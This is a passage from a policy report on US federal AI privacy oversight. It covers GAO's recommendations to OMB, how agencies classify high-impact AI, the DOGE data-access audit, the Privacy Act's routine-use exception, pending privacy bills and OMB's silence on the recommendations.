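- **License plates.** Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed a license plate tool from deployed to pilot, though the tool had been operating since September 2025. ICE also deleted its answers about safeguards, all of which had read "in-progress".
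- **Translation.** ICE disclosed that a high-impact translation tool had been in use since June 2025. Its earlier inventory had listed the tool as not yet deployed.

A downgrade can be correct, since an agency may learn that a system matters less than it first thought. But unless the agency explains the downgrade, outsiders can't tell whether it was correcting a mistake or avoiding requirements. OMB could enforce its existing rule that agencies publish their reasons for such decisions.

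Few agencies used waivers, the exception that requires the most explanation. FedScoop found one in use, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a system that searches documents for lessons learned. The Energy Department had waived the system's independent review even though it classified the system as not high-impact, which meant no waiver was needed. Agencies more often reclassified systems. In April, for example, the department moved two Microsoft Copilot tools at another laboratory out of the high-impact category.

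### How classification decides which safeguards apply

Agencies told OMB that 110 AI uses were on its list of presumed high-impact uses but did not meet the definition of high-impact. DHS made this determination often. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that DHS's January 2026 inventory had 46 active uses in this group and 51 that were high-impact.

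One of the 46 was ELITE, a tool from the company Palantir that helps immigration officers find people. It uses generative AI to extract information from documents such as warrants. DHS reasoned that the tool produces only standardized addresses, and that these are not a principal basis for any decision. But the tool poses a privacy risk even if an officer makes the final decision, because a wrong address could send officers to somebody else's home.

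Parts of the same department also applied the test differently. Brookings found that ICE exempted uses whose output was not the "principal basis" for a decision, while CBP classified some uses as high-impact even though it said their output was not the sole basis. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that agencies had kept the high-risk label on 175 and removed it from 32. In more than half of the removals, the reason was that AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

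OPM's August 2026 hiring memo interprets the test for high-impact AI as it applies to hiring. OPM concludes that AI is generally not high-impact when agencies use it to write job announcements, evaluate applicants, check files before an offer, or analyze hiring data. Its main argument, quoted in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), is that a decision has its own justification when an official "independently reviews supporting data, evaluates the decisional logic" and then adopts the AI's work. Having a human present would not be enough without this review.

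Suppose an agency uses AI to rank 400 applicants by their resumes. The hiring manager reads the top 20 files closely, interviews five people and chooses one. OPM's argument works well for those 20. The manager never looks at the other 380, so the ranking is probably the principal basis for rejecting them. Reading all 400 files at five minutes each would take about 33 hours, and the ranking would then save little time.

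The classification would change the safeguards as follows.

| Safeguard for the resume tool | If high-impact | If not high-impact |
|---|---|---|
| PIA and Privacy Act notice | Where the general laws require them | The same |
| Contract limits on the vendor's use of data | Required | Required |
| Testing before deployment | Required | Not required by M-25-21's high-impact rules |
| AI impact assessment, including privacy | Required | Not required |
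| Monitoring for effects that may violate privacy law | Required | Not required |
| Human review and appeal | Required when appropriate | Not required |

The resumes contain the same names, addresses and work histories in both columns, so the category is a poor guide to how much personal data a system could leak. An agency could follow OPM's advice and still never test whether the tool reveals one applicant's details in another's summary.

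ICE had taken a more cautious view of such a tool in January 2026, when it listed as high-impact an AI system that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score resumes. Testing and an impact assessment were still in progress then, and by July ICE had retired the system. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that agencies had been "overly cautious" about AI in hiring. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clear instructions but objected that a tool can strongly influence an outcome and still not be covered by the safeguards.

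A tool that drafts job announcements has little need for an appeal process, and because of OPM's memo, agencies don't have to argue about it. Tools that evaluate applicants are different, and OMB could require a privacy test for them without declaring every hiring tool high-impact.

### Would better guidance have prevented known problems?

Two cases suggest different answers. The first is Mobile Fortify, an app that lets immigration agents photograph someone in the field and compare the face with government records. It can also check fingerprints. CBP and ICE began using it in May 2025, a month after OMB issued M-25-21.

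DHS classified the app as high-impact. Yet eight months later, its inventory showed that ICE had not finished the AI impact assessment or identified the app's potential impacts. ICE also had no completed system for detecting privacy violations, no adequate fail-safe, and no appeal process for people who disputed a result.

GAO's recommended list of privacy risks would probably not have prevented this. OMB had already told agencies to complete an impact assessment before deploying high-impact AI, but it also gave them until April 2026 to document compliance, which made the assessment easy to postpone. Requiring new systems to comply from their first day would have helped more, if OMB had enforced it. Better privacy guidance could still have improved the assessment once ICE wrote it, for example by prompting staff to consider how long the app keeps photographs of people it fails to match.

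In the second case, the Veterans Health Administration was buying a model to predict chronic diseases among veterans. The agency reported in its 2024 inventory that it was "unclear how the company obtained the data" from veterans' medical records used to train the model, according to Gizmodo's *Federal agencies lack critical information about some of their riskiest AI systems*. The company may have obtained the records lawfully, but the privacy problem is that the agency was buying the model without knowing how the company got them.

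Here, specific guidance could plausibly have made a difference. M-25-21 now requires the impact assessment for high-impact AI to cover how a vendor collected its data, but OMB doesn't explain what an agency should do if the vendor can't or won't answer. OMB could tell agencies not to sign a contract until the vendor has stated in writing where any personal data came from. An official could follow that advice without expertise in machine learning.

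### GAO's audit of DOGE's access to data

GAO's *DOGE* (2026), published on 29 September, covers access to agency systems and data security. Its findings are relevant to how carefully agencies control personal data that an AI system might later use. They do not show whether M-25-21 works, because GAO did not examine AI guidance in the report.

President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in January 2025 to modernize federal technology and told agencies to give its central office full and prompt access to unclassified records and systems. GAO tried to find out what DOGE teams could reach at six agencies and whether they followed security rules. Four agencies reported that the teams had access to more than 23 systems, some containing personally identifiable information. None gave GAO enough information to determine the extent of that access.

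VA and the Small Business Administration did not respond to GAO's requests about the systems. FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026) reported that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration argued GAO had no authority to conduct an audit requested by a committee's ranking member, but GAO disagreed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau provided some records, which showed that six DOGE members had received a privacy briefing and four had finished security training.

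In April 2026, GAO reported that a DOGE team at the Treasury Department had received broad access to three federal payment systems while security and privacy controls were incomplete. As a result, one team member had failed to secure information properly. GAO made six recommendations, and Treasury's payments bureau had implemented none by September. At the National Labor Relations Board, GAO found no evidence that DOGE staff had entered the systems it examined.

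The missing records would make it hard for GAO to audit whether agencies protect personal information when they use AI, which its March report did not attempt. GAO would need access to test results, system logs and unpublished impact assessments. Brookings notes that the public inventories don't cover AI deployed through DOGE, so GAO would also have to ask agencies to identify those systems. The missing records do not prove that anyone misused data at the six agencies.

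## Which gaps can only Congress close?

Only Congress can extend the Privacy Act to more people and more kinds of data, give people new rights to sue federal agencies over privacy, or pass a national privacy law for companies. GAO did not rate OMB on three challenges: gaps in the law, slow legislation, and the belief that privacy is unattainable. But OMB already has considerable power over one of the largest gaps, the Privacy Act's "routine use" exception.

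### A patchwork of laws

The United States has no comprehensive national privacy law. Congress has written separate laws for federal agencies, health care, financial institutions and other sectors, and states have added their own. GAO notes that most of the existing laws do not explicitly address AI.

The panel's main example came from health care. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) covers health plans, health care providers, data clearinghouses, and outside companies that handle patient information for them. The panel warned that if a hospital uses another company's software to look for signs of cancer in patients' X-rays, the X-rays could be used without authorization.

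That risk is real, but it is not a very good example of a gap in the law, because HIPAA would normally cover a company that analyzes X-rays for a hospital. A clearer example is a patient uploading the same X-ray to a consumer chatbot, because the chatbot's owner is usually not working for a hospital or health plan.

One gap in the Privacy Act itself is that it protects only citizens and permanent residents, as *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government* (2026) points out. A foreign student on a visa therefore lacks most of the act's rights, although a later law extended some of them to citizens of certain countries. The paper is a plan for reforming the act, published in February 2026 by the office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of the six members of Congress to whom GAO addressed its report.

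The act also defines a "record" as information that includes a name or another identifier, so the table of hospital visits with the names removed would probably not qualify, even if an AI agent could identify some of the patients for a few dollars. OMB's definition of PII is broad enough to cover the table, but OMB can't change the act's definition.

### How a routine use works

The Privacy Act has 13 exceptions to its rule against disclosing records without consent. Routine use is the most flexible, according to APDU's *The “Routine Use” Exception in the Privacy Act of 1974* (2026), a guide from an association of public data users. For a disability claim, it could work like this:

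1. The claimant gives the agency her medical records so that it can decide her claim.
2. The agency publishes a notice that lists the routine uses of its claim files. One of them allows disclosure to other agencies "to prevent improper payments". The agency can also add routine uses later.
3. Another agency asks for the files. The first agency checks that the disclosure fits the notice and that its purpose is compatible with the original one. A federal appeals court requires both, in a ruling available on FindLaw.
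4. The agency sends the files without asking the claimant. It must log the disclosure, and she can generally ask to see the log.

The compatibility check is weak because the act doesn't define "compatible". According to Trahan's office, the same court has accepted disclosures that "would not actually frustrate" the agency's purposes in collecting the information. The Transportation Department collects complaints about the safety of trucking and bus companies, and one of its routine uses lets it send those complaints to foreign governments for counterterrorism.

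Now suppose the second agency wants two million claim files to train a fraud model. The stated purpose, "to prevent improper payments," doesn't specify a method, so it could cover training a model as well as checking a list by hand, and the first agency might not need a new notice. If the second agency never looked up the files by name, its copy might not be a system of records, in which case it would not have to publish a Privacy Act notice either. It would probably still need a PIA. The claimant could find out about the transfer from the first agency's log, but only if she asked for it.

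Some real notices are about this broad. In February 2020, before DOGE existed, the Treasury Department published a routine use for "identifying, preventing, or recouping improper payments". Trahan's office reports that the government cited it in court five years later to defend DOGE's sharing of taxpayer information with agencies and officials outside Treasury.

In March 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to add a similar routine use to their notices, and OMB supplied the wording that August. The wording limits disclosures to eligibility checks through Treasury's Do Not Pay system but does not specify whether those checks may involve AI.

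Routine uses can also protect people. APDU calls them a "policy escape valve", but adds that the wording of a published notice limits what the agency can legally do. For example, a notice that allowed disclosure only to check whether a named claimant had died would not cover training a fraud model.

### Internal use and exempt systems

GAO calls routine use an "exemption" and explains it with a footnote about a different part of the Privacy Act, one that lets agencies exempt whole systems of records from some requirements. A third provision covers use by an agency's own staff.

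| Provision | What it allows | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Routine use | Disclosure outside the agency without consent | A compatible purpose and a published notice |
| Need to know | Use by the agency's own staff without consent | Staff need the record to do their jobs |
| Exempt system | Withholding certain rights, such as access to one's own record | A published rule that gives the reasons |

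The need-to-know provision matters most for AI that agencies build themselves. *The “Routine Use” Exception in the Privacy Act of 1974* (Barnes and Bernstein, 2026) explains that the staff's duties don't have to be compatible with the purpose for which the records were collected. "Agency" here can mean a whole department, such as the Justice Department. A data scientist in another part of the department could therefore train a model on claim files without relying on the routine use exception, if the work was part of their duties. The act does not require the department to log this.

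The government used the same provision to defend DOGE staff's access inside Treasury. GAO's report doesn't discuss that provision, so the panel's warning about routine use covers only part of the problem.

An agency can exempt some record systems, such as certain investigative files it uses to decide whether someone is suitable for a federal job. The rule on consent would still apply, so the exemption would not let the agency send the files to an AI company. But the applicant might be unable to see or correct an error in the file, and an AI system that reads the file could repeat the error.

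### Slow legislation and skepticism about privacy

GAO's panel warned that AI may have changed by the time Congress passes a law about it. GAO's own suggestions to Congress show how long that can take:

- In September 2013, GAO suggested that Congress consider strengthening consumer privacy law to reflect changes in technology and the market.
- In November 2024, it suggested that Congress direct a federal body to issue government-wide guidance or regulations on protecting civil rights and civil liberties when agencies collect, share and use data.

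As of March 2026, Congress had acted on neither. The second suggestion would not even have required Congress to settle the rules itself.

Congress can move faster on privacy. It passed the Privacy Act about 17 months after a federal advisory committee proposed the principles behind it in July 1973, and the Watergate scandal helped create the political will. Politics has also caused much of the delay since then. Quinlan (2026) reports in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* that general privacy bills failed in 2022 and 2024, partly because lawmakers from California and other states did not want to override their own states' laws.

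The panel worried that people who think privacy is a lost cause won't bother to build protections. Congress can't change that belief by law, but successful protections might weaken it. VaultGemma's developers, for example, detected no memorized training data in the model. Skeptics have a stronger case about information that is already public, which AI can now link to a name very cheaply.

### Bills before Congress

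Members of Congress have introduced several relevant bills since early 2025:

| Bill | Main change | Would it affect federal agencies? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Act Modernization Act (S. 1208) | Cover all PII that agencies process, and limit disclosures to what is necessary | Yes | In a Senate committee since March 2025 |
| Traveler Privacy Protection Act (S. 1691) | End the use of facial recognition by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | Yes, but only one use of AI | Introduced in May 2025 |
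| SECURE Data Act (H.R. 8413) | Give consumers national privacy rights | No, it regulates companies | In House committees; hearing in June 2026 |
| GUARD Financial Data Act | Make financial institutions disclose how they use AI with personal data | No | Introduced in April 2026 |
| Federal Data Stewardship Act | Let courts order agencies to stop sharing data improperly | Yes | Introduced on 3 December 2026 |

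These bills will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless they become law first. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any that expire.

Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats introduced the *Privacy Act Modernization Act of 2025*. It would cover anyone in the United States, including students on visas, and information that someone could reasonably link to a person, perhaps including a table of hospital visits. It would also limit disclosures to the "minimum necessary", according to a summary by PolicyRisk. An agency could then have to justify sending two million complete files when a few fields would do.

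The Federal Data Stewardship Act, announced by Representative April McClain Delaney's office in *Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections* (2026), is narrower. It would also restore reporting to Congress and close what the office calls loopholes in the Privacy Act. Its four cosponsors are Democrats as well. Neither bill is likely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress without Republican support.

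The SECURE Data Act has Republican sponsors but would do little about GAO's findings. It would cover businesses that handle the data of more than 200,000 people a year and have at least $25 million in revenue, as well as some smaller ones that sell data, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *The SECURE Data Act*. It would not change the rules for the data in a disability claim held by a federal agency. The bill also doesn't mention AI, MeriTalk reported.

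In *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026), supporters such as the think tank ITIF prefer the bill to earlier proposals because it borrows provisions that states have already tried. In *Springtime in Washington means it’s time for another round*, Kerry (2026) argues that the bill deepens the divide between the parties, in part because it would override state laws so broadly. In September, a director at the privacy association IAPP told Quinlan that the chance of a consumer privacy law passing in 2026 was "vanishingly small".

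Of the five bills in the table, the TSA bill would regulate an agency's AI most directly. It would give TSA three months to end its facial recognition program and dispose of the data, according to IAPP's *US federal government privacy obligations bill tracker*. None of the five would set general rules for how agencies test or buy AI.

Trahan's office proposes a more ambitious change that is not yet a bill. Congress would replace the routine use and need-to-know exceptions with a list of approved purposes, such as responding to data breaches. Agencies could no longer write vague purposes for themselves, but an agency with a good new reason to share data might have to wait years for Congress to add it to the list.

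### Should the rules be in a statute?

A statute is harder to undo than guidance. OMB's 2024 requirement to tell people when AI led to a decision against them lasted just over a year before OMB dropped it. If Congress had written that requirement into law, OMB could not have removed it with a memorandum.

Congress can also give people rights they can enforce in court. The Privacy Act already lets people sue an agency that refuses to show them their records. A right to sue to stop improper sharing would be especially useful for AI, because compensation paid afterwards would not remove a claimant's diagnosis from a trained model.

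Courts can already act against improper sharing. In October 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote about a ruling that OPM broke the law by disclosing personal records to DOGE. But that was about 21 months after President Trump created DOGE.

The main argument for guidance is that OMB can change it quickly. OMB replaced its AI memoranda in about ten weeks, while the Privacy Act still depends on whether an agency looks up records by name, a test better suited to paper files. A law that required a particular method for removing data from AI models could also become outdated.

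GAO's panel wanted rules to be technology-neutral, but it also wanted privacy laws to address AI explicitly. Congress could meet both goals by writing people's rights into the statute and letting OMB set the technical methods. For example, Congress could require agencies to tell people when an automated system contributed to a decision against them. That requirement would apply to a fraud score today and to any tool that later replaces it. OMB could then specify how to test these systems for leaks and update the tests as models changed.

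EPIC wants Congress to require explicit consent before agencies use personal information to train AI. This rule would suit a general chatbot, which doesn't need any particular person's records, but it would work badly for a fraud-detection model because people committing fraud could refuse consent.

### What OMB can do without Congress

OMB has at least twice told agencies to adopt specific routine uses, for data breaches in 2017 and for improper payments in 2025. It could narrow routine uses the same way. For example, it could tell agencies to state in each notice whether the recipient may use the records to train AI, and to check separately whether training is compatible with the reason they collected the data.

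OMB could ask agencies to log when their own staff use records for training, even though the Privacy Act doesn't require it. It could also update its guidance on privacy impact assessments and propose changes to the law.

These steps would better protect the disability claimant without a new statute. But OMB could not give the student on a visa a right to sue under the Privacy Act, and a future director could withdraw the guidance with another memorandum.

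## How has OMB responded to the recommendations?

OMB had not responded to either recommendation by late July 2026, four months after GAO made them. It does not appear to have issued guidance since then that would meet them, so both are probably still open in December. OMB has not publicly rejected them. GAO would also accept information that OMB shared with agencies through a council or training course, which outsiders might never see.

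### What OMB has told GAO

During the audit, GAO asked OMB whether it planned to name the privacy risks that agencies should consider, and why its guidance did not fully address eight of the ten challenges. GAO reports that OMB sent no comments or documents in reply. GAO later sent a draft of the report to OMB, the Commerce Department and the National Science Foundation. Commerce and the foundation replied that they had no comments, and OMB did not provide any.

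In April 2026, GAO's web page for the report listed both recommendations as open. On 28 July, MeriTalk asked Marisol Cruz Cain, the GAO director responsible for the report, whether OMB had responded. "We have heard absolutely nothing from OMB," she said. She knew OMB was working on AI guidance, but it had not told GAO whether the guidance would include any of the recommendations. She added that OMB is "always working on AI guidance", so its current work is weak evidence that privacy guidance is coming.

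By law, OMB's written statement on the recommendations was not due until 22 September, eight weeks after Cruz Cain spoke. Agencies do not have to publish these statements, so OMB may have sent one that the public has not seen. Such a statement might only explain why OMB disagreed.

### How GAO closes a recommendation

GAO keeps a recommendation open until it has confirmed what the agency did, even if the agency agrees with it. In December 2023, for example, GAO recommended that OMB issue the AI guidance that federal law required, including advice on removing barriers to AI and a template for agencies' plans. OMB agreed and issued M-24-10 in March 2024. GAO's page for that report describes OMB's progress as of May 2024 but still shows the recommendation as open.

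GAO can also close a recommendation that an agency never carried out. In August 2024, OMB had 37 priority recommendations from GAO. Over the next two years, OMB implemented 11 of them and GAO closed eight others as no longer valid. GAO also removed the priority label from five and added seven new ones, which left 20.

The two privacy recommendations could outlast the current guidance, since neither names M-25-21. If OMB replaced that memorandum, as it replaced M-24-10, GAO would have to check whether the new one named any privacy risks.

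To close Recommendation 1, OMB has to "specify examples" of known risks. This may not require a memorandum, since GAO suggests that the Federal Privacy Council or the Chief AI Officer Council could pass this kind of information on to agencies. To close Recommendation 2, OMB would probably have to cover all eight topics it lists, but it could use a different channel for each.

One of those routes is the training the AI Training Act already requires. Its next update could include a session on testing models without exposing real records. But the session would mainly reach people who buy and manage AI, and the staff who write privacy impact assessments might never attend.

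### OMB's memoranda since the audit

GAO's assessment describes OMB's guidance as of January 2026. The White House's list of OMB memoranda, as of 9 July, includes 11 from 23 January onward, none with AI or privacy in its title. Four cover the status or reopening of agencies, and others cover subjects such as discount rates and civil penalties.

Three of the 11 concern security: one on software and hardware, one on logging and network visibility, and one on moving to encryption that quantum computers should not be able to break. Better encryption would help protect stored disability claims, but it would not stop a model that had memorized the claims from revealing them.

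OMB's *Reinforcing Transparency, Accountability, and Oversight of Federal Technology* (2026), or M-26-10, does less than its title suggests. OMB issued the memo on 31 March, five days after GAO published its report. The memo required the chief information officers of large agencies, except the Department of War, to send OMB monthly lists of the technology contracts they approved personally, plus any that their delegates approved for digital services to the public. The sixth and final list was due on 10 October, unless OMB extended the requirement.

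M-26-10 also directs agencies to collect vendors' prices and usage figures and share them across government. The memorandum does not mention AI or privacy. OMB may have learned from the monthly lists about some of the AI that agencies were buying, but the memorandum does not direct agencies to report whether a product handles personal information.

The most relevant recent memorandum, M-26-04, came out in December 2025, shortly before GAO's cut-off. It does not mention privacy, but its guidance on unbiased AI is about as specific as GAO would like OMB's privacy guidance to be. OMB listed documents to request from vendors and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures, which must include a way for staff to report outputs that break the rules. Contracts should also let the agency end the deal if a vendor refuses to fix a problem.

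M-26-04 also covers models that agencies build themselves, for which GAO found no AI-specific privacy rules. OMB expects an agency that develops a language model to document how it trained and evaluated the model, what controls it built in, and how it handles user feedback. This documentation is meant to show that the model is truthful and politically neutral. OMB could also ask agencies to document what personal data went into training and how much of it the model revealed in testing. That would be a useful start on privacy for in-house AI and would require few new procedures.

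A July 2025 presidential order required OMB to write M-26-04, and OMB finished it in less than five months. OMB doesn't have to follow GAO's recommendations. M-26-04 shows that OMB can write detailed AI rules fairly quickly, but not that it intends to do so for privacy. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

### Guidance from other agencies and the two councils

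The National Archives' guidance on AI and federal records, the closest thing to a practical manual that agencies received in 2026, meets neither recommendation. The National Archives expressly left privacy out in its notice of 21 August, and the guidance would not count as OMB's work in any case.

The guidance still affects how long agencies keep personal information. The National Archives advises that copies of agency records used to train AI are likely to be federal records themselves, and agencies may dispose of federal records only under an approved schedule. If an agency copied 20,000 claim files to train a fraud model, its privacy official would probably want to delete the copies as soon as training ended, but would first have to find a schedule that allows this. That may be easy, because agencies can destroy some "intermediary" records after using them to create a later record.

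Chatbots raise a similar problem. If a caseworker pastes a claimant's letter into a chatbot, saves the exchange in an agency system and circulates it to colleagues, the prompt is likely to be a federal record. If the exchange stays only on the vendor's platform, it may not be a record, because the agency has not necessarily "received" it. An agency could follow this advice exactly and still not know whether the caseworker should have pasted the letter, which is the privacy question.

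Other agencies' work could help OMB if OMB chose to share it. GSA's standard contract language for AI might provide examples, but only for AI that agencies buy. The Office of the National Cyber Director issued the national cybersecurity strategy in March, and Cruz Cain was waiting for the plan to implement it. She hoped the plan would cover privacy in more depth than the strategy, much of which she said "had to do with cyber".

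The two councils are harder to assess. In May 2026, the Federal Privacy Council's public list of OMB's privacy guidance had no entry on AI newer than the April 2025 memoranda. The list included a November 2025 memorandum on drones but not M-26-04, which contains the unbiased AI rules, so the council apparently did not regard those rules as privacy guidance.

That list covers only OMB's own documents. Either council could have circulated a template or briefed agency officials without publishing anything, and GAO might accept that as addressing some of the eight topics. But OMB would have to tell GAO, and it had not done so by late July.

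### OMB's priorities and its record with GAO

In OMB's M-25-21, Vought links the AI guidance to President Trump's order to advance American "global AI dominance" and promote responsible innovation. When OMB issued the two 2025 memoranda, the White House (2025) quoted Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, as saying that agencies had fallen behind on AI "largely due to unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". He also said the policies would increase public trust.

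GAO's recommendations can be compatible with these aims. A page of examples could reduce the bureaucracy that Barbaccia complained about, because an official who knows which risks matter can approve a harmless tool faster, though a long new checklist for every chatbot would add to it. Officials at most of the agencies in GAO's 2025 study of generative AI had already called existing federal policy a possible obstacle.

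*Greg Barbaccia to leave federal CIO role at end of August* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Barbaccia planned to leave OMB at the end of August 2026. His departure came about three weeks before OMB's written statement was due, but it can't explain OMB's earlier silence.

For years, OMB has carried out a smaller share of GAO's recommendations than the rest of the government has. The table uses figures from Government Executive's *OMB’s Unfinished Business on Improving Government Performance* (2019) and *White House Tells Watchdog It Won’t Comply With Some Priority Suggestions* (2021), and from GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to Vought dated 4 August.

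| Year | Open recommendations to OMB | Of these, priority | Share of past recommendations implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 148 | About 20 | 61% |
| 2021 | 153 | 44 | Below the rest of government |
| 2026 | 176 | 20 | 50% |

OMB's 2026 rate covers recommendations that GAO made five years earlier. Agencies across the government had implemented 77% of the recommendations they received. If OMB's rate held, each privacy recommendation would have roughly an even chance of being implemented by 2031. This estimate is crude because the rate covers every subject on which GAO advises OMB. The rate also doesn't indicate whether eight months without visible action is unusually slow.

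The figures span administrations of both parties, so the low rate did not begin with the current one. The lack of a response does look different. In 2021, OMB told GAO that it would not comply with several priority recommendations, because it considered the changes unnecessary or had already dealt with the problem. In response to GAO's December 2023 report on AI, OMB agreed with one recommendation and disputed another, saying it had recently acted. OMB has given GAO no such arguments to answer on the privacy report, and its officials also declined to meet the auditors for GAO's 2025 review of AI requirements. Two cases are too few to show that OMB has a policy of not responding.

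### What Congress can do

GAO used its August letter to Vought to highlight fraud, improper payments and an unfinished inventory of federal programs, but not AI privacy. Highlighting AI privacy might have raised the pressure on OMB.

That leaves Congress. GAO addressed the privacy report to six Democrats:

- Senator Maria Cantwell, ranking member of the Senate commerce committee
- Representative Frank Pallone, ranking member of the House energy and commerce committee
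- Representative Robert Garcia, ranking member of the House oversight committee
- Senator Martin Heinrich
- Senator Ron Wyden
- Representative Lori Trahan.

Wyden's bill and Trahan's plan to change the Privacy Act both came before GAO's report, so neither is a response to it.

Congress could write the recommendations into law or attach conditions to OMB's funding. Either would require a majority. A committee could also call Vought to testify and ask him whether OMB accepts the recommendations, but ranking members don't control the hearing schedule. They can easily write to OMB and publish the letter, but OMB can ignore it.

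The House oversight committee is among those that should have received OMB's written statement by 22 September, so Garcia's staff could find out whether it arrived. The law that requires this statement also requires an agency to send another to the appropriations committees with its first budget request after that deadline. OMB's request should come in 2027, and the committees, which decide its funding, can then ask what it has done.
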